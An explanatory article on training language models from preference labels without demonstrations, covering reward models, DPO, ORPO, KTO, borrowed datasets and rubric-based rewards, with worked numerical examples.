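# Fine-tuning language models with preference labels when no demonstrations of the task exist

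## Demonstrations, preference labels and what is missing when no dataset exists

Fine-tuning means training a language model further, after it has learned to continue text from a large corpus, so that it does a particular task well. Developers usually start with demonstrations, which are prompts paired with the kind of output the model should produce. For many tasks, they have no demonstrations worth using. They can then train on preference labels, which are judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. If no preference labels exist for the task either, they may use labels collected for another task.

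In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue short book excerpts in "vividly descriptive" prose. They had plenty of books, and first trained the model on those so that it would write like fiction. But they had no demonstrations of the task, which would have been excerpts paired with vivid continuations that somebody had written to that instruction. Instead, they collected about 5,000 choices. For each one, a paid labeller read an excerpt and four continuations sampled from the model, then picked the best. Each choice contains three preference labels, since the winner beats each of the other three continuations. In each pair, the better response is called "chosen" and the worse "rejected".

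One of their excerpts ends with a traveller glancing behind her for pursuers. Before preference training, the model continued it with "There were no signs of anyone." After training, one of its continuations began "Kaya crouched low, her eyes wide in the moonlight." A reader who wants vivid writing will choose the second, even if they couldn't have written it. O'Connor (2025), in *Instructions and Alignment (II)*, makes the general point that a preference judgement requires an opinion about the end result but no knowledge of how to produce it. Lambert, in the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this gap between judging and writing among the main reasons preference training works, and says it exists for models as well as people.

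Judgements can be unreliable even when they are easy to make. When Ziegler and colleagues compared their own picks on two other tasks, positive-sounding fiction and summaries of Reddit posts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. They agreed with the hired labellers on 38% of the fiction and 46% of the summaries. Because a single label is weak evidence, training has to average over many labels.

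The chosen response also only has to be better than the rejected one. O'Connor shows a pair adapted from a public dataset in which a user asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen answer reads "It can be helpful against colds, but may make you stink." That would be a poor demonstration of how to answer a medical question, but it is useful as the preferred answer in a pair where the rejected one promotes garlic as possibly one of the best natural antibiotics. Lambert points out that a model can learn from a well-labelled pair even when both responses are wrong.

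Preference labels can come from sources other than hired annotators choosing between responses. Developers turn ratings into pairs by matching a high-rated response with a lower-rated one, and in mathematics a program can pair a correct answer with an incorrect one. Users also supply labels. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) includes 6,858 votes, each comparing two websites that anonymous models built at a user's request, and counts only votes from people who spent at least a minute using the sites. Many more people can judge which of two browser games plays better than could program either one.

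### Why the demonstrations are missing

"No demonstrations" can describe three situations, and the remedy differs between them.

Sometimes nobody can write a good demonstration. The voters on those websites mostly could not, but a professional developer could, so a team with money could pay for demonstrations. Money doesn't help when the output has to be better than anything the available experts produce, which is now common. According to Lambert, stronger models now write better answers than most human writers can provide at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. A person who writes demonstrations for a model that already does the task better may well teach it to do worse, but their judgement between two of its outputs can still be useful.

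In other cases people could write good demonstrations but would charge too much. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. The difference must grow with the length of the output, since trying out a small web application takes a minute or so and building one takes much longer. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference label in 2026 at a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars, so 5,000 labels would cost from 5,000 dollars to over 50,000. A developer can also compare the cost of having a stronger model write the demonstrations, which Lambert says has largely replaced human writing for this purpose. Cost is therefore a weaker reason to go without demonstrations than it was in 2019, though it still matters where no existing model does the task well enough to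 copy.

Sometimes demonstrations exist but are poor, and a model trained to imitate them reproduces whatever mixture of quality they contain. Rafailov and colleagues point out that a coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes, but its own output should resemble the rare good code in its training data rather than the average. They add that a model should know about a misconception held by half of all people without asserting it in half of its answers on the subject. Reference answers can be bad enough that readers prefer a crude alternative. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its human-written summary, though a habit of rewarding copied text may explain part of that preference. Poor demonstrations can still show a model the format and rough length of an answer, and preference labels can then separate the better answers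 from the worse.

### What supervised fine-tuning needs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce demonstrations token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of the demonstrated response, and $\pi_\theta$ for the model, whose adjustable parameters are $\theta$. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

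$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

At each position the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* gives the example of a loss dropping from 2.3 to 1.8, which means that the typical probability of the right token has risen from about 0.10 to about 0.17. Developers use the same formula for pretraining on raw text. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of Lambert's RLHF Book, explains that in instruction fine-tuning they also mask the prompt, so that the model learns to produce responses and not to predict what users will type.

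Every token of the demonstration counts as correct in this sum, and no term represents a wrong answer. Without demonstrations, there is nothing to sum.

When a developer has no demonstrations of a task, such as writing vivid fiction or building working web games, the starting point is usually a model already trained on demonstrations of many other tasks. Most preference pipelines need a model that can follow instructions, and a model fresh from pretraining may respond to a question about the capital of France with more questions about capitals. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the usual order, in which labellers write demonstrations for fine-tuning, then compare the fine-tuned model's outputs, and reinforcement learning follows. After preference training, the model keeps the starting model's behaviour in whatever the labels don't cover.

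### From comparisons to a score

A preference label contains no target text to imitate, so developers need some other way to turn it into a training signal. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 as a description of choices between two items. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B is

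$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred with probability 0.73, and one whose reward is higher by 2 with probability 0.88. The model allows for disagreement between labellers because the response with the lower reward still has some chance of being preferred, and that chance is greater when the rewards are close.

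The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 100 to the reward of every response to a given prompt changes no probability. Unlike a good demonstration, preference labels therefore cannot show whether the responses to that prompt were all excellent or all terrible, no matter how many are collected.

Nobody observes the hidden rewards. Developers estimate them with a reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. They train it on the labelled pairs with the loss

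$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over the dataset, where $y_c$ is the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response. If the reward model scores both alike, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the chosen response ahead by 2 the loss falls to 0.13, and if it puts the rejected one ahead by 2 the loss is 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. Ziegler and colleagues used the same idea with four options in place of two. They had tried asking people for absolute scores, and found that people could not give consistent ones.

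The trained reward model can score responses that no person has read, which makes a few thousand judgements enough to train on. It also introduces errors, because the scores become less reliable as responses differ more from the kind the labellers compared.

### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

Once developers have a reward model, they can use it to improve the language model by trial and error. They draw a prompt, let the language model write a response, score it with the reward model, and adjust the language model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The most common algorithm for this has been proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. This process needs no demonstrations, only prompts, a reward model and a starting model whose responses are not all bad.

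Left to itself the process drifts towards whatever text the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the trained model for departing from it. They maximise the average over prompts and sampled responses of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The logarithm measures how much more likely the response has become than it was at the start. Its average over the trained model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The constant $\beta$ scales the penalty. With $\beta = 0.1$, if a response has become about seven times more likely (a log-ratio of 2), 0.2 is subtracted from its reward.

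According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model among responses that the reward model can score accurately and stops the model from collapsing into a few high-scoring answers. In the fiction task, where the labellers were judging style, Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. They adjusted $\beta$ during training so that the average log-ratio for descriptive writing settled at about 6. The reference model supplied everything that makes a passage readable except the vividness, which came from the labels. A developer without demonstrations depends on the reference model in this way, and if it is weak, the output will have faults that the labels were not meant to correct.

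### Direct preference optimization

The pipeline described so far involves training two models and sampling from one of them throughout. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, optimizes the same objective by training the language model directly on the labelled pairs.

The derivation starts from a known result. For a given reward, the model that maximises the penalised objective is

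$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted, each response gaining or losing according to its reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To compute it one would have to sum over every possible response to the prompt, which is out of the question, and this had kept the formula from being of much practical use. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and solved for the reward:

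$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big].$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it is the same for the chosen and the rejected response. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Subtract one from the other and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains contains no separate reward, only probabilities that the language model and the reference model can compute, and putting it into the reward-model loss gives the DPO loss. Write $\Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log-ratio of a response, the amount by which training has raised its log-probability above the reference model's. Then

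$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big).$$

The reference model is normally the product of supervised fine-tuning, although developers can also run DPO without such a model.

With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the loss on one preference pair starts at 0.69, because the model and the reference model are identical and both log-ratios are zero. If training then raises the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 relative to the reference model and lowers that of the rejected response by 3, the chosen response becomes about seven times as likely as before and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. Multiplying these changes by $\beta$ gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, a margin of 0.5. The modelled probability that a person prefers the chosen response is now $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, and the loss is $-\log 0.62$, or 0.47.

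Each pair's effect on the model is also weighted by how badly the model currently orders the pair. The weight starts at 0.5 and has dropped to 0.38 by this point. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without the weighting.

If the log-probability of the chosen response instead falls by 2 and that of the rejected one by 7, the margin is still 0.5 and the loss still 0.47, but the model has become about seven times less likely to write the response that people preferred. Lambert describes this as one of DPO's main known weaknesses, and adds that its practical effect is not well understood. The lost probability goes to responses that appear in neither half of the pair. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response would raise its probability, whereas DPO guarantees only that it gains relative to the rejected one.

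Lambert interprets controlled comparisons of DPO and reinforcement learning as showing that DPO performs slightly worse, but considers the choice of algorithm far less important than the starting model and the data.

### When the preference labels are missing too

For preference data, it matters which model wrote the responses. On-policy responses are sampled from the model being trained. Lambert describes a looser usage in preference work that also includes responses from a closely related model, such as an earlier checkpoint. Off-policy responses come from other sources, such as other models or people, so the labels may compare texts that the model being trained would hardly ever write.

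Ziegler and colleagues had no demonstrations, but they had on-policy labels for the quality they wanted. Many developers have neither. According to Lambert, even a small contract for human preference data costs about 500,000 dollars and may take six weeks, and much of the early data is thrown away. Vendors favour large customers. The buyer also needs a working training pipeline before the first batch arrives, or the labels will become outdated as the model changes. Many newcomers instead use labels from another model or a ready-made reward model.

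A pseudo-label is a preference label that a model or a rule produces and that training treats as if a person had given it. Pseudo-labels can at least address the right task, and one from a model costs under a cent. However, Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels are consistent but have a lot of bias. Noise averages out over a large dataset, but consistent bias does not, and the trained model learns it.

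The other option is to use a borrowed preference dataset, which means reusing existing labels from a source domain in the target domain where the model will work. The supply is smaller than the number of public datasets suggests. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released all of its human preference data and their collection methods. He names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent sets of human preference data.

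A developer with no demonstrations of a task can still have preference labels for it. If the developer instead borrows labels collected for a different task, the data contains no judgements of the target task either. For example, when someone who wants vivid fiction trains on labels for chat answers, nobody has judged the data for vividness, so any improvement in the fiction must come from what the two kinds of writing have in common.

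## Ways to use an existing preference dataset in place of new human data

Suppose a developer wants an assistant that answers cooking questions, but has no demonstrations or preference labels for cooking. The closest available data is an archive from an engineering forum, where readers have voted on several answers to each question. The developer can turn the archive into a preference dataset by pairing a popular answer to each question with a less popular one. Even for engineering questions, this dataset has weaknesses. Shi, Chen and Zhao (2023), in *SAFER-INSTRUCT*, point out that forum votes lean heavily towards majority opinion, and that people ask forums different questions from the ones they ask language models.

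The developer can still use these pairs in several ways. Some would train the cooking assistant to write like the engineers, while others would use the engineers' answers only to learn what readers prefer.

### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses, then DPO

In the standard DPO procedure of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference model writes both responses in every pair, and people then label them. In an existing dataset, another model or a person wrote the responses. If the developer has the model that wrote them, it can serve as the reference model. If not, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses, as if these were demonstrations. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model and then train the fine-tuned model with DPO on the full pairs.

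When the model that produced a dataset's response pairs is unavailable, another model can be fine-tuned on the chosen responses before DPO. This is meant to reduce the mismatch between the two models. A model that has never trained on anything like the dataset may give both responses in a pair tiny probabilities, and DPO would then adjust the relative probabilities of texts the model would hardly ever generate. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses first makes that kind of text more likely.

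Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue experiment used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has about 170,000 conversations between a person and an assistant. Each conversation ends with two responses from an unidentified large language model and a label showing which one a person preferred. They had no fine-tuned model to start from, so they fine-tuned the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B on the chosen responses and then ran DPO. GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's chosen responses on held-out, single-exchange conversations. The DPO model improved on the chosen responses, while fine-tuning alone did not. DPO also did about as well as sampling 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeping the one a reward model scored highest, a method that takes far too much computation for everyday use.

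The experiment shows that the procedure can work with labels collected on another model's responses. It does not show whether the procedure works when the task changes, because the training and test conversations came from the same dataset.

This procedure still uses demonstrations, because fine-tuning trains the model to copy the chosen responses, including their subject matter, tone, length and mistakes. It works only if those responses would be acceptable answers to the target task. A response that won its comparison, such as O'Connor's garlic answer, may not be.

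For the cooking assistant, the developer would first fine-tune the model on thousands of engineering questions, using the most popular answer to each as a demonstration. For a question about how tightly to bolt an aluminium housing, that answer might give a torque, explain that aluminium threads strip easily and suggest a trial on scrap metal. The developer would then freeze a copy of the fine-tuned model as the reference model and run DPO on the preference pairs, so that the model comes to favour this answer over one that reads "tight, but not too tight". The resulting model would be used to answer cooking questions. This assumes that good answers about bolts and bread have much the same structure, and that the model's knowledge of bread survives the training. A cook would also benefit from a figure, a reason and a warning, but fine-tuning would equally teach the model to cite engineering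 standards, which cooking answers don't need.

### ORPO, which joins the two steps

Fine-tuning on chosen responses can also make rejected responses more likely. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small pretrained model, on only the chosen responses in the Helpful and Harmless data, and the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses rose together. The SFT loss has no term that penalizes wrong answers, so a model learning to write dialogue also becomes more likely to write bad dialogue. This does little harm if DPO follows, because the fine-tuned model could plausibly write either response in each pair. If the developer stops after fine-tuning, the model has learned the domain but very little about the preference.

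Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) adds a penalty to the SFT loss so that a single round of training does both jobs. Let $p(y)$ be the typical probability that the model gives to each token of response $y$ (the geometric mean), and let the odds of the response be $p(y)/(1-p(y))$. The loss is

$$L_{\text{ORPO}} = L_{\text{SFT}}(y_c) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_c)}{\text{odds}(y_r)}\right).$$

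If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen response and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.67, and their ratio is 1.5. Applying the logistic function to the logarithm of that ratio gives 0.6, so the penalty is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51. Hong and colleagues set $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.25 for their larger models. When $\lambda$ is 0.1, the penalty adds 0.05 to the loss of 0.69 from imitating the chosen response.

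The penalty uses odds because the same gap between two probabilities gives a larger log-ratio of odds than of probabilities (0.41 versus 0.22 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4). The penalty therefore shrinks before training has made the rejected response very unlikely. A harsher penalty could suppress too many of the rejected response's tokens while the model is still learning the domain, and many of those tokens also belong in good answers.

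ORPO needs labelled pairs and a pretrained model. It uses no reference model, so each batch requires half as many forward passes as in DPO. Imitation of the chosen responses dominates the loss, so those responses serve as demonstrations, as they do in the two-stage procedure. Switching to ORPO therefore doesn't help a developer whose chosen responses are unsuitable.

On models of 2024 and earlier, ORPO compared well with the two-stage procedure of SFT followed by DPO, though not in every case. Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. With GPT-4 as the judge, the ORPO version beat an older OpenAI model in 71.8% of comparisons, and the two-stage version beat it in 50.6%. With Llama-2 7B, their two-stage run produced text too poor to evaluate, which suggests that they had not found good settings for it. On the Helpful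 and Harmless data, a reward model scored ORPO's outputs above DPO's 71% of the time for an OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters, but only 42% of the time for one a tenth of that size.

### DPO without fine-tuning first

If the chosen responses are poor demonstrations, the developer might skip the imitation stage and run DPO directly on the pretrained model, which also serves as the reference. This requires no data beyond the preference pairs, but it assumes that the pretrained model already writes usable responses and only has to learn which ones people prefer.

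*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that applying DPO to pretrained Llama models without earlier fine-tuning made their responses much longer, and that the models rambled and invented whole conversations. This is probably because a pretrained model has not learned to answer once and then stop. DPO rewards a difference in probability between two responses, and a model can widen that difference without learning where an answer ends.

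The result applies to raw pretrained models. An instruction-tuned model has already learned the format of an answer from other people's demonstrations, so a developer who starts from one can run DPO on the engineering pairs without first fine-tuning on the engineers' answers. Skipping that step leaves the mismatch that Rafailov and colleagues wanted to reduce, because the model would seldom have written either forum answer.

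### KTO, which splits the pairs

The main subject of Ethayarajh and colleagues' paper is a method that needs no pairs at all. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains on single responses, each marked good or bad. The name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With $\Delta(y)$ again standing for the log-ratio of a response, the loss is the average over the dataset of

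$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is marked good,}\\[4pt] \lambda_U\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-\Delta(y))\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is marked bad.}\end{cases}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model. Computing it properly would require a lot of sampling, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios, and replacing any negative average with zero. If training makes a good response more likely only by moving the model away from the reference model everywhere, $z_0$ rises too and the loss barely improves. To lower the loss much, the model has to learn what distinguishes the good response.

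KTO gives every response its own loss term, so it penalises a fall in the chosen response's probability even when the DPO loss can go down. In the DPO example where the log-probability of the chosen response fell by 2 and that of the rejected one by 7, the loss on the pair went down. Under KTO, with $\beta=0.1$, both weights at 1 and $z_0$ at zero, the term for the chosen response rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The term for the rejected response falls by more, from 0.50 to 0.33, so the total still drops, but the chosen response's term gives training a separate incentive to raise that response's probability again.

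To use an existing preference dataset with KTO, the developer labels every chosen response good and every rejected response bad, which turns $n$ pairs into $2n$ examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this a naive assumption. If both engineering answers in a pair are excellent, the one with fewer votes gets the same label as a dangerous answer, and if both are useless, one is still labeled good. KTO therefore depends on the absolute quality of the chosen responses, though less completely than imitation does. For data with ratings, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest labeling every response above a threshold good, and a developer could do the same with a forum's vote counts.

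The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. Ethayarajh and colleagues got the best results when the total weight of the good examples was 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With one good example for every ten bad, this means a $\lambda_D$ of 10 to 15 and a $\lambda_U$ of 1. On Llama-7B, KTO beat DPO trained on all the pairs even with up to 90% of the good examples discarded. *SLIME* (2026) also describes KTO as tolerant of this imbalance, and *MR-Align* (2025) applies KTO to factual accuracy in reasoning models.

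The comparisons between KTO and DPO vary considerably in strength. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained an already fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, KTO scored 53.5% on school mathematics problems, DPO 40.0% and ORPO 36.5%, though starting from a fine-tuned model removes ORPO's main advantage. On a different dataset, they kept only one response per prompt, which removed 72% of the training data. KTO's responses beat the dataset's reference responses in 63% of comparisons, and DPO's did so in 60%. The margins of error overlap, so this result is better evidence that KTO can work without pairs than that it beats DPO.

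"KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization" reports that KTO, unlike DPO, can start from a sufficiently good pretrained model without being fine-tuned first. Llama models with 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well without that step. Qwen2.5 3B was an exception in the paper's later figures. Skipping the step raised its win rate in open-ended answers from 13.0% to 16.6% but lowered its score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 32.4% to 20.4%.

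KTO nearly ignores examples that are very easy or very hard for the model. In noisy data, a very hard example may be mislabeled, but it may also be the most informative. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore recommend DPO for preference pairs with few errors and contradictions, and KTO for the noisier data typical of public datasets.

### Reusing the labels through a reward model

A developer can also use the existing preference pairs only to train a reward model. The reward model then scores new responses that the assistant writes to prompts from the target task.

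For the cooking assistant, this requires a collection of cooking questions, which are much easier to find than good answers. The developer starts from an instruction-tuned model and trains a reward model on the engineering pairs. The assistant then writes, say, eight answers to each cooking question, and the reward model scores them. The developer can use the scores for reinforcement learning with the usual KL penalty, or run DPO on pseudo-labelled pairs made from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question. The simplest option is best-of-N sampling, which needs no further training of the assistant. The assistant answers each user's question N times, and the user gets only the top-scoring answer. Rafailov and colleagues consider this impractical even for moderate N, since every query requires generating N responses.

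Whichever option the developer picks, it is safest to compare scores only between answers to the same question. The labels determine only the differences in reward between those answers, so an answer about pastry that scores 3 is not necessarily better than an answer about fish that scores 1.

The language model is never trained to copy the engineering answers, so unsuitable chosen responses do less damage here than in the two-stage procedure or ORPO. The procedure instead assumes that a reward model trained on engineering answers can rank cooking answers correctly. If a user asks how to tell when caramel is ready, one answer might give a temperature of 170 °C, and another might recommend stopping when the sugar is the colour of an old copper coin and smells nutty. A reward model that has learned from engineers' votes to favour figures with units may prefer the first, even if the cook has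 no thermometer. However, the reward model starts as a copy of a language model whose pretraining text included plenty about food, and it may apply a general notion of a clear, correct answer to a new subject.

The method also depends on what the assistant can already write. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Large Language Model Post-Training*, that off-policy responses can introduce behaviour that the model would not reliably produce alone, whereas on-policy training improves what it does in use. If none of the eight caramel answers mentions that wet sugar crystallises when stirred, a reward model cannot add the point.

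### Replacing the labels with written criteria

If a borrowed dataset has suitable prompts but its labels reflect the wrong criteria, the developer can keep the prompts, write down what a good response must do, and have a language model relabel the pairs or produce new ones. This works only if the model can apply the written criteria and they cover most of what matters.

Later work followed the approach of Anthropic's constitutional AI, published in 2022. According to Rafailov and colleagues, a language model already trained on human feedback produced extra preference data for a particular quality, such as harmlessness. People supplied only the written criteria for its judgements. Shi and colleagues mention that some candidate responses were the model's revisions of its earlier answers.

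Shi and colleagues' Safer-Instruct replaced the prompts as well, by working backwards from bad responses. Their problem was that GPT-4 would not write the harmful text that a safety dataset needs for its rejected side, while human-written examples were already available in hate-speech collections and on forums. They built pairs from them in four steps:

1. They fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations between users and ChatGPT with the order reversed, so that it learned to produce the prompt when given the response.
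2. They gave this model harmful texts, and it generated a request that each text might have answered.
3. GPT-4 judged the requests, and they kept only those it considered unsafe to answer.
4. GPT-4 wrote the preferred response and then checked it, and the original harmful text became the rejected one.

The result was 10,254 pairs. The filters kept 65% of the hate-speech material but only 28% of the material on self-harm. One author checked a sample of 200 and judged 99% of the preferred responses appropriate, although many were the stock sentence "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." DPO on these pairs made an Alpaca model (LLaMA tuned to follow instructions) less harmful than versions trained on human safety labels, and it remained about as good in ordinary conversation. By comparison, one human-made safety dataset of around 40,000 examples cost at least $60,000 in crowd workers' pay alone.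 This approach was easy with harmful text because almost any refusal is better than hate speech. A faulty recipe is harder to use because someone has to know what is wrong with it and write one that works.

Simple rules can also produce labels. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) uses rules such as choosing the longer response, the one with more numbers or the one with the more positive tone, and combines them in a statistical model that weights each rule by its estimated reliability. The length rule agreed with people only 52% of the time on the Helpful and Harmless data, but 70% of the time on a smaller set of expert comparisons. The combined labels improved reward models that had few original labels, and helped less as the number of original labels grew. Hauptvogel and colleagues chose their rules by studying labelled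 pairs from each dataset. The cooking developer has no labelled cooking pairs to study, and would have to assume that cooks prefer the same kinds of responses as the engineering forum's users.

### Rubrics as rewards

More recent work gives the judging model a rubric, a list of criteria it can check one at a time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in rubrics to the fact that reinforcement learning in mathematics and programming can use a program to check the answer, while most other tasks have no such check. The paper distinguishes between a single overall verdict, scores on several dimensions, and "atomic" rubrics, in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

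Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used yes-or-no criteria to train a 7-billion-parameter model on questions in medicine and science. For each question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria and sorted them into essential, important and optional points and pitfalls to avoid. The model in training wrote 16 responses, and a judging model scored each one against the criteria. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. In one version the reward was the weighted share of criteria that the response met,

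$$r(x,y)=\frac{\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j},$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential point, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall.

The cooking developer could apply this to a user who has run out of baking powder and wants to make pancakes with baking soda. Telling the user to add an acid such as buttermilk or lemon juice is essential. Giving an amount of soda is important, suggesting that the user sift it into the flour is optional, and recommending an equal swap for baking powder is a pitfall. An answer that only mentions the acid and avoids the pitfall earns 1.9 of a possible 2.9 points, a score of 0.66. An answer that meets every criterion except the acid also scores 0.66, although the pancakes won't rise properly without it. Gunjal and colleagues found such fixed weights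 brittle, and got their best results by giving the judging model the whole rubric and asking for one overall rating.

The developer can use the scores as rewards for reinforcement learning, or pair the best answer to each question with the worst and run DPO. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) cites earlier work that used rubrics this way to build preference pairs about images. Very little of the borrowed engineering dataset remains by this point. Relabelling the engineering pairs with general criteria, such as stating quantities and putting steps in order, would keep more of it. But the responses would still be about engineering, and Gunjal and colleagues found that one fixed list of general criteria worked worse than criteria written for each prompt.

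The criteria have to come from a person or model that knows the subject. Gunjal and colleagues normally gave the model that wrote the rubrics a reference answer to each question, which is a demonstration. To measure how much these answers helped, they trained on 3,500 medical questions and tested on 1,000 others, scoring the responses with rubrics written by physicians. Training with rubrics based on reference answers gave a score of 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% from rubrics written by people. Without reference answers the score was 32.0%, which is the relevant figure for a developer with no demonstrations. The score was 23.9% when the judging model rated each response from 1 to 10 without a rubric during training. Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers reached only 20.4%, so the experts' knowledge was more useful as a source of criteria than as text to imitate. The test somewhat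 favours rubric training because it also uses rubrics.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use subject experts to guide the criteria in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. For the cooking assistant, that would mean paying a cook to list what a good pancake answer must contain. This is quicker than writing the answers but still requires someone who can cook.

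## What theory says comparisons can and cannot teach

Developers usually get a better language model by first training a reward model on preference labels than by using DPO to train on the same labels directly. This is surprising because no person reads the responses the reward model later scores, so the extra step adds no human judgments. By the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, further processing can lose information about where data came from but cannot add any, so the extra step should not help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains the result by applying to models the idea that choosing between answers instead of writing them helps only if choosing is easier.

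### When judging is easier than producing

Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, training a reward model first gains nothing over training directly on the preference labels. Both methods produce the same language model if the reward model and the language model can express the same set of rewards and training finds the exact optimum. They then compared the methods in practice by training small Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. Both runs started from the same fine-tuned model and used the same human labels, the DPO loss and the same settings. The offline run trained directly on the labelled pairs. In the online run, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a pseudo-labelled pair. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online run's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when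 they trained on smaller fractions of the labels.

Their explanation is that a good judge can follow a simpler rule than a good writer. Checking a route through a maze only requires confirming that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while walking the maze requires the right turn at every junction. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples, so a limited set of labels may be enough to learn the judge but not the writer. Online training then searches only among writers that do well by a simple rule, while offline DPO has to search among all writers.

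Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked the best of several about as well as a reward model of the writer's size, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them. They also tried removing this advantage. When summaries were only two words long, and so required little writing, online training added only about one point to offline DPO's win rate. When they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, a score that roughly counts how many words of a human-written summary reappear in the same order, online training brought no gain. Computing that score requires the human-written summary, and a model given that summary could simply copy it.

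These results fit the explanation better than the alternatives tested. For instance, if the online run had won only because it saw more text, nearly tripling the number of prompts should have helped, but it barely did. However, the evidence comes from small models on one kind of task, and every run started from a model already fine-tuned on demonstrations. The evidence can inform how to use preference labels after that step, but it doesn't measure how much they can achieve without demonstrations.

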